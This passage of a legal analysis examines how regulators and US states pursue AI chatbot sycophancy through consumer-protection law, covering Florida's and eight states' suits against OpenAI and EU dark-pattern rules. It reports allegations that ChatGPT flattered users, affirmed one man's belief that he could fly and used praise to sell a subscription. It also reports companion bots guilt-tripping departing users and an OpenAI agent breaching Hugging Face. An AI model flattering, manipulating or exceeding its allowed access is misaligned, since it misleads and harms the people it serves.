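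FTC staff raised some of these concerns early, in blog posts from 2023 and 2024. In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, Atleson, a lawyer in the agency's advertising division, wrote that building bots to act human is a deliberate design choice that inherently risks manipulating people into harmful decisions, even by accident. He also told companies not to use people's attachment to a bot to sell them more services. The posts were staff advice without legal force, and they are a poor guide to how today's commissioners would decide a flattery case.

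### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and it shows how government lawyers have used allegations of sycophancy. The Florida Attorney General brought ten counts against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The state still has to prove its allegations.

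Florida gives flattery a large role in its account of the facts. It describes sycophancy as a "design feature" particularly dangerous for adolescents, and cites a psychologist's warning that constant agreement may teach them to expect the same from friends and parents. It alleges that OpenAI profits by having ChatGPT affirm whatever users tell it, because this leads to longer conversations, which supply more training data to improve the product and encourage users to buy more expensive subscriptions.

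Allan Brooks's experience is the clearest example of how this is supposed to work. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he would need the paid version to develop his mathematical theory further, and he bought it immediately. If that is right, flattery led directly to a sale, which is much closer to a conventional consumer injury than the delusion itself. It also resembles the sales tactic Atleson had warned companies against. Another user, an accountant named Eugene Torres, asked ChatGPT whether he could fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building believing he could. It allegedly told him that if he "truly, wholly believed" it, he would not fall.

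The Miami Herald reported that the complaint "repeatedly returns" to sycophancy. Yet the word doesn't appear in any of the ten counts. It is also missing from the state's own announcement, Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, although a law-enforcement official quoted there does warn of "a machine programmed to please". The four unfair-practice counts cover flattery only indirectly:

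| Count | Legal theory | Closest allegations to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair and immoral practices | Features that promote compulsive use, inadequate safety testing, pretended human emotions |
| II | Unconscionable practices | The same features, offered on take-it-or-leave-it terms |
| III | Deception | False claims about safety, testing and ability; first-person and emotional language that suggests a human |
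| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | None |

Florida could still argue at trial that sycophancy is unfair, because its complaint lists unfair practices only as examples and each count incorporates the earlier factual allegations. Under Count I, the state could present flattery as one of the features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". Count II fits less well, since unconscionability in Florida requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided contract terms, and flattery isn't a contract term.

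Count III is probably the easiest of these to prove, because it rests largely on what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested and capable of complex tasks. It cites an advertising campaign in which ChatGPT helps a family tamale business with pricing and staffing, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The café owner would have a much stronger deception claim if she had seen advertisements like these, because she could cite the company's own promise of competent business advice without having to treat a chatbot's compliment as a corporate statement.

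Florida's lawyers had good reason to plead false safety claims. Such claims are specific enough for a court to compare with the evidence, and the FTC presumes that they matter to consumers. If Florida's courts take the same approach, the state won't need to prove that flattery injured any particular person. The state would have a harder case if it pleaded flattery itself as the unfair practice, because it would have to say how much agreement is too much and then meet all the conditions that are hard to meet in the café case.

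The disadvantage is that Florida could win its challenge to OpenAI's safety claims without any court deciding whether flattery is unlawful. OpenAI could obey an order to stop calling ChatGPT safe and leave the model as flattering as before. This may become the standard pattern. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also mainly accused it of making unfounded safety claims.

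### Gaps in the flattery allegations

Florida would need more evidence to make sycophancy central to its case. It calls the behaviour "purposeful", while OpenAI says it was an accident of training. An accident isn't a complete defence, because the unfairness test is based on injury, and Florida treats a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. But Florida would need internal evidence to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users in order to sell subscriptions, and its complaint relies mainly on press reports, outside research and OpenAI's public statements.

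The dates also cause difficulties for Florida. To show that GPT-4o was sycophantic, the state quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's answers had become disingenuous. OpenAI was describing the update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025, but the complaint applies the admission to the model used by Brooks and by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to the complaint's chronology, Raine had died by 15 April and Brooks's conversations took place in May, so neither case coincides with the update. Florida will need other evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic before the update and remained so afterwards. Such evidence may well exist, since OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in the model before the update.

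Florida's allegations about testing focus on the original GPT-4o launch in 2024, when OpenAI allegedly cut months of safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google. The complaint doesn't cite OpenAI's second account of the update, in which the company admitted that it lacked a sycophancy test and that testers had doubts. Those admissions would connect inadequate testing to flattery much more directly.

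A Florida court will also want to know how flattery affected people in Florida. Brooks is Canadian, and the Florida incidents that the complaint describes in most detail are killings in which ChatGPT allegedly supplied practical information, such as how to operate a gun or dispose of a body. Those allegations are far more serious than bad business advice, but they mostly concern the information ChatGPT gave and would do little to prove that excessive praise is unfair.

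Florida has also made the weighing of benefits harder for itself than necessary. It alleges in several places that the dangers outweigh any benefits of using ChatGPT, so OpenAI can cite everything useful the chatbot does, from writing code to explaining homework. If Florida challenged only excessive agreement, it would only have to show that the harm outweighs the benefits of excessive agreement.

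### Penalties, proposed orders and OpenAI's response

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but the complaint does not specify how to count violations. The maximum would be $500,000 if a court counted 50 misleading advertisements as one violation each, or $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million Florida users. Florida also wants OpenAI to pay damages, return money to consumers and give up profits from the alleged violations.

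The complaint seeks permanent orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, warn of ChatGPT's risks and follow detailed rules on data from children under 13. It doesn't seek orders requiring OpenAI to measure sycophancy, publish the results or keep sycophancy below any limit. A court that accepted the allegations about compulsive use could still issue an order covering flattery, but it would have to devise the standard itself.

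On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from using the chatbot to prolong conversations to keep users engaged. The state also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and wants to bar minors in Florida from using it. The restriction on prolonging conversations comes closest to addressing flattery, but a chatbot can praise a terrible plan in a single reply without prolonging the conversation.

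In the motion, Florida also asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* that the Attorney General argues the company can't properly regulate its own technology. Much of the evidence Stan describes concerns OpenAI's autonomous agents, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Florida is therefore using a consumer statute to seek something close to frontier-safety regulation. Misleading advertisements and compulsive features would be weak grounds for granting this request, which has little to do with flattery.

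OpenAI's reported response to the suit has so far mainly concerned which court should hear it. By July the case was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). OpenAI fought to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*) without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

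OpenAI's arguments in other cases give some idea of what it may say next. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. That argument could matter a great deal to Florida's defective-design count, but much less to the unfair-practice counts. The state doesn't need to establish that ChatGPT is a product for those counts, because Florida's statute covers "any good or service" and any other "thing of value".

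## What regulators and attorneys general can demand

Before a state sues, its officials have often asked the company for information and warned it publicly. Many of these lawsuits end in settlements. A developer may have to hand over documents early in this process, but it doesn't have to change its chatbot until it agrees to or a court orders it to.

### Demands for information

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the harm that companion-style chatbots might do to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

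The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve chatbot characters, and what they tell users and parents about risks. Full answers on testing and engagement could reveal whether a company knew that a more flattering version kept people talking longer. Georgetown Law's list of questions for AI companies covers similar ground, but it comes from former officials, who can't force anyone to answer. The FTC study is less useful for someone like the café owner, an adult who wanted business advice, because it focuses on young people.

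The companies had to supply information but did not have to change anything. The FTC did not say whether or when it would publish the results when it announced the study. If it keeps them to itself, they will be of little use to state regulators or injured users.

The FTC's 2026 investigation is a bigger threat to developers because it could lead to a lawsuit. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes an Axios report that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and details of privacy policies.

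Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic expects the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

These reports don't mention sycophancy, but the same powers would work well in a sycophancy case. The FTC could compare a company's advertisements with its internal test results to check whether the company had promised reliable advice while knowing that its model tended to agree with users. Testimony could help where documents are ambiguous. For example, an investigator could ask whoever approved OpenAI's April 2025 update why they went ahead despite the testers' doubts.

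States can demand information too. New York is leading 42 states in an investigation of OpenAI over product safety and privacy, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, 15 states demanded answers about the experimental OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa led that group and sued OpenAI ten weeks later, citing the hacking among its complaints.

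### The letter of December 2025

The most detailed official demands about sycophancy are in the letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies on 9 December 2025. The senders included officials from the District of Columbia and several US territories. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the effort, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The recipients included Apple, Microsoft and companion-app makers such as Chai AI and Nomi AI.

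The Attorneys General define sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and give examples of its effects, such as fuelling users' anger "in ways that were not intended". They took most of these examples from the second account OpenAI published of what went wrong with its April update.

The attorneys general also call sycophantic outputs "dark patterns" and warn that companies could be liable for using them. They base the label on the DarkBench study rather than a statute. The label fits awkwardly with their definition of sycophantic outputs, which describes an accident of training, while people usually think of a dark pattern as something a company designed.

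Most of the letter's 16 demands apply to "delusional" outputs as well, a term that covers anything false or likely to mislead the user. A chatbot that simply gets the number of Saturn's moons wrong has produced a delusional output in this sense. The demands that bear most directly on sycophancy are:

| Subject | What the attorneys general want companies to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results before each rollout |
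| Audits | Accept independent audits that regulators can review, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval |
| Recall | Maintain proven procedures for recalling a chatbot if the company can't stop its dangerous outputs |
| Warnings | Keep a clear warning on the screen where users type, and directly notify people who may have received harmful outputs |
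| Incident reporting | Log incidents and fixes publicly, publish response times (for example, 24 hours for high-risk outputs), and release complaint statistics |
| Executive responsibility | Name the executives responsible, link performance reviews to safety, and separate decisions about model safety from efforts to raise revenue |
| Training | Teach the people who rate answers for RLHF about sycophancy, and report publicly where models may be sycophantic |

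The remaining demands mostly concern children, protection for whistleblowers, and when to alert parents, police or mental health professionals.

A testing requirement would have filled the gap in OpenAI's checks in April 2025, and the company's quick return to its earlier model suggests that recalls are practical. The attorneys general's demand that companies notify users who may have received harmful sycophantic replies would be harder to apply, because they don't say how much flattery makes a reply harmful. Klem and Peters classed most of ChatGPT's results on personal quarrels as sycophantic in their tests, so a cautious company might have to notify almost everyone who had asked about an argument with a friend.

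The on-screen warning might not have helped the café owner much. The attorneys general want it to cover "unintended and potentially harmful outputs", so a company could probably comply by making its usual notice about mistakes more prominent, without mentioning flattery.

Training the people who rate answers may also reduce sycophancy less than the attorneys general expect. They blame RLHF for sycophancy, but if much of it arises earlier, as Yang and colleagues found in small models, developers would also have to examine the data they use before RLHF.

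The letter is not binding, so a company could ignore its January deadline without breaking any law, though it would risk an investigation or a lawsuit. The Tech Digest report on the letter says the companies did not respond to requests for comment. The attorneys general had asked for replies by email and for meetings, so a company could answer them without commenting publicly.

A state could still use the letter in court as evidence that a recipient had notice of the problem, where penalties depend on what a company knew or should have known, as in Florida. A recipient would struggle to claim in 2026 that it had never considered sycophancy a consumer-protection issue.

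Some of the signatories later sued. Florida filed its case in June 2026, and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed the letter: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a suit by Kentucky, another signatory, as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws.

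### Eight lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's is a Democrat.

The states could have sued jointly, but separate suits let each use its own consumer law and put its case to a local jury. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). His Kansas counterpart, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills had not received a committee vote.

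The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Most of the injuries they allege in support of it are physical or could lead to physical harm, including suicide, violence and the effects of dangerous medical advice. The states also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which are closer to the café owner's situation.

The states allege that OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT flatter users. Nebraska's announcement, reproduced in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), calls ChatGPT "designed to be overly agreeable and feign human compassion". According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say this design encourages people to trust the chatbot and spend more time with it. This allegation is much more damaging to OpenAI than the letter's description of an unintended effect, but harder to prove.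 The states will need internal documents showing that OpenAI wanted the flattery, or at least kept it because it was good for business.

Arizona goes further than Florida, whose ten counts never mention sycophancy. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary, one of Arizona's counts accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by hiding its use of dark patterns, including sycophancy, to make users dependent. This is close to the omission theory that would best suit the café owner. Arizona has to show that OpenAI used sycophancy to make users dependent, didn't tell consumers, and so misled them about something that mattered.

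OpenAI can answer that it hid nothing, since it published two accounts of the problem in the spring of 2025. Arizona could reply that few customers read company blog posts, and that those accounts described an update OpenAI had already withdrawn. A reader could reasonably have concluded the problem was over. If OpenAI's later tests showed its models were still sycophantic, Arizona's argument would be much stronger.

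In another count, Arizona alleges that it is unfair to offer "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. The café owner used a chatbot for work an accountant might otherwise have done, so a ruling on this count could help people like her even if the court did not address flattery.

The suits differ in other ways. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents and has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Montana also relies on its privacy law, which restricts design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of a service without consent. Arkansas adds negligence and defective-design claims. It seeks $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

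The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and some want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. The second order would require a consumer court to decide a question that AI researchers have not settled. Requiring OpenAI to test for sycophancy and disclose the results would be more modest and would address the alleged harm to consumers much more directly.

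OpenAI's reply has mostly been about teenagers. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the company cited its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, and said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the states' allegations may predate it. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of that version's protections don't work as intended. None of these measures would have made the chatbot more candid with an adult.

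*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will also argue that the law protects ChatGPT's replies as speech, and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. The second argument is a serious obstacle to claims that flattery injured particular users, but it is weaker against the deception claims, which don't usually require proof of injury.

A decision in Iowa helps explain why the states rely so heavily on those claims. In May a judge let most of the state's consumer-fraud suit against the gaming platform Roblox continue, including its deception claims and some of its unfairness claims, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026). Iowa alleges that Roblox misled parents about its safety tools. The state filed its OpenAI case in the same county court. A similar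 ruling against OpenAI would let the state start demanding internal documents and questioning employees under oath, though the Roblox ruling doesn't show that Iowa will win either case.

That stage, called discovery, could produce the best evidence yet about sycophancy. The states could ask for OpenAI's test results, its experiments on user retention and its records of complaints from April 2025. They could also ask for usage logs, but OpenAI would probably object on grounds of cost and users' privacy. Courts often keep such material confidential, so the public might see little of it before a trial.

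### What a settlement can impose

The states are following the strategy that worked against Meta. In August 2026, Meta agreed to strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, values the settlement at $18 billion. Other accounts call that figure a maximum, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the total at $16.7 billion.

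New Mexico sued Meta separately and won at trial. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, the company knew they weren't. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. OpenAI therefore has good reason to take the deception claims seriously, even if no court ever rules on flattery.

For sycophancy, the duties in a settlement could matter more than the money. A consent order, a settlement that a regulator or state can enforce by law, may govern for years how a company develops products. The best-known example is Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which had accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and follow new rules for 20 years. It had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and record each review. An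 independent assessor had to check the privacy programme, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter.

A similar order on sycophancy could require OpenAI to test every significant update, record the results and have an outside assessor check them. The order would cover modified products as well as new ones, so it would apply to changes like the April 2025 update. An executive would also have to sign the results. These duties would make several of the letter's main requests binding.

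The FTC has also used settlements to police claims about AI. DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the limits of its service. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The settlement bars DoNotPay from claiming that it does unless the company has evidence. A similar condition could stop a developer from advertising expert business advice until it had checked how often its chatbot approved bad plans. But the developer could also comply by dropping the advertisement without changing the chatbot.

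The parties to a settlement can also negotiate how to measure sycophancy and how much to allow, which is easier than asking a judge to invent a standard. They would have to specify whether the company must test its consumer app or only its API, and they should cover subtle flattery as well as open praise.

Settlements usually come late. The states' litigation against Meta began in 2023 and took almost three years to settle. If the cases against OpenAI take as long, they will end in 2029, more than four years after the April update. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, the model behind that update, so an order that addressed only one model's faults would be useless by then. Judges can act sooner by issuing temporary injunctions, but a state has to persuade them to intervene before a full trial.

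A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. If OpenAI had to make ChatGPT more candid while its competitors did not, some users might leave for a more flattering chatbot. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest this is a real risk. Other developers might improve their products to avoid being sued, but they would not be legally bound by OpenAI's order. Soon after Meta settled, it urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. OpenAI has responded to the eight lawsuits by calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

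## Whether dark-pattern rules cover what a chatbot says

In December 2025, the attorneys general called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a label they took from a research benchmark. Lawmakers had already written rules against manipulative design, mostly with websites in mind. It is unclear whether rules about buttons and tick-boxes also cover compliments from a chatbot.

### Sycophancy as a design trick

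Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for website designs that trick people into doing things they didn't mean to do, such as buying travel insurance with a flight. Researchers have since applied the term to games, social media and now chatbots. The fullest list for chatbots is in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group. It describes 37 patterns.

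The researchers started with dark patterns that others had already named and kept those that could arise in a chatbot. They then worked out how each might appear in conversation, looked for examples in current products and grouped the results into five themes. This method is good at showing what could happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does. At least one of the 37 patterns, making people pay to avoid losing something they already have, had not yet appeared in a chatbot.

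Sycophancy has no settled place in the taxonomy. The main description is under false emotional connection, because agreement makes a chatbot more likeable and strengthens the user's bond with it. The summary mentions it under misleading information, and a cross-reference puts it among tactics for prolonging engagement. All three placements make sense, but they would lead a lawyer to different claims. Misleading information suggests a deception case, while an emotional bond matters more if the company exploits it to sell something.

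The case for the "dark pattern" label rests largely on incentives. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria says that the incentives behind dark patterns on social media haven't changed, and that chatbots now "pick up on our values in conversation and mirror them back". Many users also mistake flattery for an objective view, which makes it harder to resist.

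A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user further in the direction they were already going, whereas a classic dark pattern such as a pre-ticked box pushes everyone towards the option that pays the company. The chatbot encourages the would-be café owner to sign her lease, and it would encourage a more cautious person to keep her job. The company earns nothing from either decision and gains only if the praise brings users back or persuades them to pay, so the dark-pattern label fits those cases best.

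### Three legal texts

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they use "dark pattern" more broadly than the law does. They note that legal definitions focus on practices that get people to hand over something of value, such as money or data.

California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, defines a dark pattern as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Voters approved this definition in 2020 as part of an amendment to the Act. Its wording is similar to that of a bill two US senators proposed in 2019 against interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices, which Congress never passed. The definition matters mainly for consent, because an agreement that a business gets by using a dark pattern doesn't count.

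Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a broader ban. Online platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users or "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability "to make free and informed decisions".

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005, before anyone spoke of dark patterns, but it can apply to manipulative design in three ways:

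- **The general clause** forbids practices that fall short of "professional diligence", roughly the care one can expect of an honest trader, and that are likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour.
- **The rules on misleading practices** cover false or deceptive information and the omission of facts that a consumer needs.
- **The rules on aggressive practices** cover harassment, coercion and undue influence.

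Under the last two, the practice must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, explains that the directive applies before, during and after a transaction, and to foreign companies that target EU consumers. It therefore covers an American chatbot company that targets them.

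### Why Article 25 misses most chatbots

Article 25 binds only online platforms, meaning services that store information and disseminate it to the public at their users' request. A private conversation with ChatGPT goes to nobody else, so the standalone app is probably outside the ban. The ban more plausibly covers Meta's assistant inside Instagram, because Instagram is plainly a platform and the assistant is part of what its users see. A companion app where people publish characters for others to talk to might also qualify. The same flattering reply could be subject to Article 25 in one app and not in another.

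The Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

That designation wouldn't bring ChatGPT under Article 25, which doesn't apply to search engines. But it would probably do more about sycophancy than Article 25 could. OpenAI would have to assess and reduce certain risks each year, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit. Those duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring tests for sycophancy, although OpenAI could argue that they cover only the search feature.

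Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. Those two laws cover most manipulation of consumers for money or data.

### Whether a reply is part of the interface

The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as "any software", including a website or an app, so a company would have a weak case for arguing that its interface consists of menus and buttons and that the chatbot's replies are content. California's privacy Act doesn't define "user interface". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require an interface, since it applies to what a salesperson says as much as to a web page.

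Some generated text can manipulate users the same way a button label can. Joshi and colleagues describe a companion app called Cute AI that shows departing users a button marked "still leave cruelly", which is clearly a dark pattern. They also cite a study in which companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI responded to 37% of users' goodbyes with guilt or hints that the user would miss out. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A law that covered the button but not the guilt-inducing sentence would be easy to evade.

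Flattery spread across a whole conversation is harder to classify because it isn't attached to a particular choice. A regulator would have to argue that the company "operates" its interface partly by setting the chatbot's tone. Joshi and colleagues support that argument. They note that developers can tune a model to be friendly or deferential, and that outputs depend on training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The gap that Klem and Peters found between ChatGPT's app and its API also supports the argument, because it suggests that something OpenAI built around the model made a difference.

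Violations would also be harder to prove. An investigator can take a screenshot of a pre-ticked box, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Joshi and colleagues warn that their own examples are illustrative and may not be reproducible. An authority would need to sample many conversations and compare the chatbot's replies with those of a franker version.

### Praise with and without a paid upgrade

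Suppose the café owner pastes her business plan, with the wages still missing, into a free chatbot. It tells her that the plan is one of the strongest it has seen, and that an idea this good deserves the paid version, which can prepare forecasts for investors. She subscribes for €20 a month. Now suppose that the chatbot gives her the same praise and offers her nothing. Assuming that the relevant law applies where she lives, the likely results are:

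| Law | Praise, then an upgrade | Praise alone |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Outside the consent rule, unless she also agrees to a use of her data | Outside the consent rule |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Excluded, because the directive covers it | Possibly covered, but only on an online platform |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably covered as a misleading practice | Doubtful |

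Subscribing to the upgrade is plainly a transactional decision. The directive bars traders from misleading people about "the need for a service", and the chatbot's praise created a false impression of such a need when the plan actually needed someone to add up the wages. The company couldn't excuse this as a single stray reply, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that wrong information given to one consumer can be a misleading practice. In that case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had told a customer the wrong end date for his contract.

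Florida alleges something similar about how Allan Brooks came to subscribe. Joshi and colleagues would call this "Pressured Selling", a pattern that can work through flattery. The directive's ban on undue influence fits less well, because it requires a trader to exploit a position of power to apply pressure. A compliment rarely amounts to pressure, but a companion chatbot that had become someone's main source of comfort might be able to exert that pressure.

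If the café owner won, she could end the subscription or recover its price, because the directive has given individual consumers their own remedies since 2022. She could also seek compensation for what she lost on the café, but she would have to prove that the misleading sales pitch caused the loss.

Without the upgrade, the directive would apply more naturally to her decision to keep using the chatbot than to her signing the lease, which is an economic decision but not one about the chatbot. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would write that into law, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Cheng and colleagues measured a greater willingness to return, which is some evidence about continued use,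 though only about what people intended.

An even more basic doubt is whether praise alone is a commercial practice. The directive covers conduct "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". A company could argue that the reply is the product itself, and that bad advice is therefore a problem of quality rather than a commercial practice. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) calls on the EU to widen the definition to cover all the "influences, designs, and interactions" that people encounter online, which suggests that the present wording leaves room for doubt.

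Article 25's wording best fits plain flattery, since "free and informed decisions" needn't involve buying anything. Even signing the lease might count. But the article applies to very few chatbots. It also exempts practices covered by the directive, so the more broadly courts read the directive, the less Article 25 will cover.

California's rule would matter if the chatbot praised a user and then asked to keep her conversations for training. If the praise substantially impaired her choice, her agreement would be invalid. The rule wouldn't require the company to make the chatbot more candid.

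In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer regulator, the AGCM, opened proceedings against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot might make things up. It closed the case about six months later, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. A consumer authority could take the same approach to sycophancy and demand a notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users. Like the Italian settlement, though, this would focus on what the company discloses and might leave the model unchanged.

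### Whether the company must intend the effect

Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns from the user's perspective, so they include chatbot behaviors that may emerge without any deliberate intent to deceive. Many people use the term more narrowly, to imply that somebody set out to trick them. Sycophancy would not fit that narrower meaning if it is an accident of training, as OpenAI says. Joshi and colleagues add that differences between platforms suggest design choices often play a part, and the differences between developers that Kran and colleagues found in DarkBench also suggest this.

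I think the intent objection is a reasonable one about language, but it is a poor legal defence. None of the three texts makes intent a requirement:

- Under California's 2023 regulations, intent is a factor but doesn't settle the matter. An interface may still be a dark pattern if the business knows about its effect and doesn't fix it, and deliberate ignorance can also count against the business.
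- The preamble to the Digital Services Act describes dark patterns as distorting choices "either on purpose or in effect".
- Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can have a practice stopped without proving intention or negligence. In the UPC case, the court treated the company's lack of intent as irrelevant.

What a company knew and did can still affect the outcome. The directive's general clause uses a standard of professional diligence, so a developer that tested for sycophancy and corrected what it found would have a much stronger defense than one that never tested. California's rule on deliberate ignorance is similar. Both give developers some reason to test, which partly offsets the incentive under US deception law to avoid collecting damaging results.

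A company that releases a model after measuring its sycophancy can't call the effect a surprise, so the stage of training at which the sycophancy arises matters less here than it might seem.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Parliament asked for legislation on addictive design in December 2023, and for regulatory gaps around dark patterns to be closed, according to its *Digital Fairness Act* page. The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and re-enact most of its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. Since the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, they are unlikely to affect any chatbot before 2028.

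Article 10 would close the main gap in the Digital Services Act. It would forbid any trader with an online interface, whether or not it runs a platform, from designing or operating that interface in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Article 10 would clearly cover ChatGPT. The word "likely" means that an authority wouldn't have to prove that anyone was deceived, and the wording doesn't require intent.

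The café owner's upgrade would be an easier case under Article 10 than under current law. Praise alone might also be covered by Article 10, because the part about manipulation doesn't mention economic behaviour. But an authority would still have to explain how manipulative praise differs from ordinary encouragement, and the word "manipulate" does little to clarify the difference.

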